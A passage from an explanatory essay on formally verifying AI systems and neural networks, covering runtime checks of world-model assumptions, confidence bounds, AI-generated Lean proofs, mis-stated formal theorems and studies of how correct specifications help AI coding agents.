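A running system can also check some assumptions itself. Dalrymple's team recommends watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but remarks that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "guarantee", but a proof that holds under certain conditions is more useful when the system can detect that those conditions have failed.

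Doubts about the model can also enter the result as a number. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A proof that covers n steps then supports a confidence of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.1%, a proof covering 100 steps gives 90% confidence, and one covering 1,000 steps gives only 37%. The formula shows how quickly small errors in the model can reduce confidence in a long proof, but the value of ε has to come from observing the world.

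Every method makes assumptions, but that doesn't show that a formal proof is the best use of effort. Fremont's team found TaxiNet's faults by simulation, without a proof, though the simulator was itself a model of the runway.

### What stronger provers change

AI systems can now prove very hard theorems. Hales's post *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (9 October 2026) lists recent results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 4 September, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI announced a proof, with a formal version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

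If similar progress reaches neural network verification, many results that are now "unknown" could become proofs or counterexamples. But a prover settles only the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. The post also reports that OpenAI had released Lean code with 290 theorems, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

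In mathematics, a successful proof can be evidence that the statement is correct. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups, and considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. A mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, and then no proof would exist.

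That evidence is much weaker for a trained network, because training can make the network satisfy a wrong requirement. For example, a stronger prover might have certified more digits for the MNIST network with certificates at a radius of 0.4, but it would not have shown that many of the balls contain images that people read as other digits.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how much a correct specification helps an AI agent solve real software problems. The agent did no better when it wrote its own specification and proved its code against it than when it had no specification. A correct specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. Part of the gain came from learning which functions were involved, but the specification still added 6.9 percentage points on average when the agent already knew this. The specification evidently contained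 information about the intended behaviour that the agent had not worked out for itself.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that such mistakes are hard to catch automatically because only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. AI can still help the user. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates conflict. For the collision-avoidance networks, AI might find an encounter in which the network continues a turn even though the other aircraft is far away. Someone who knows about flying would still have to decide whether that turn is acceptable.
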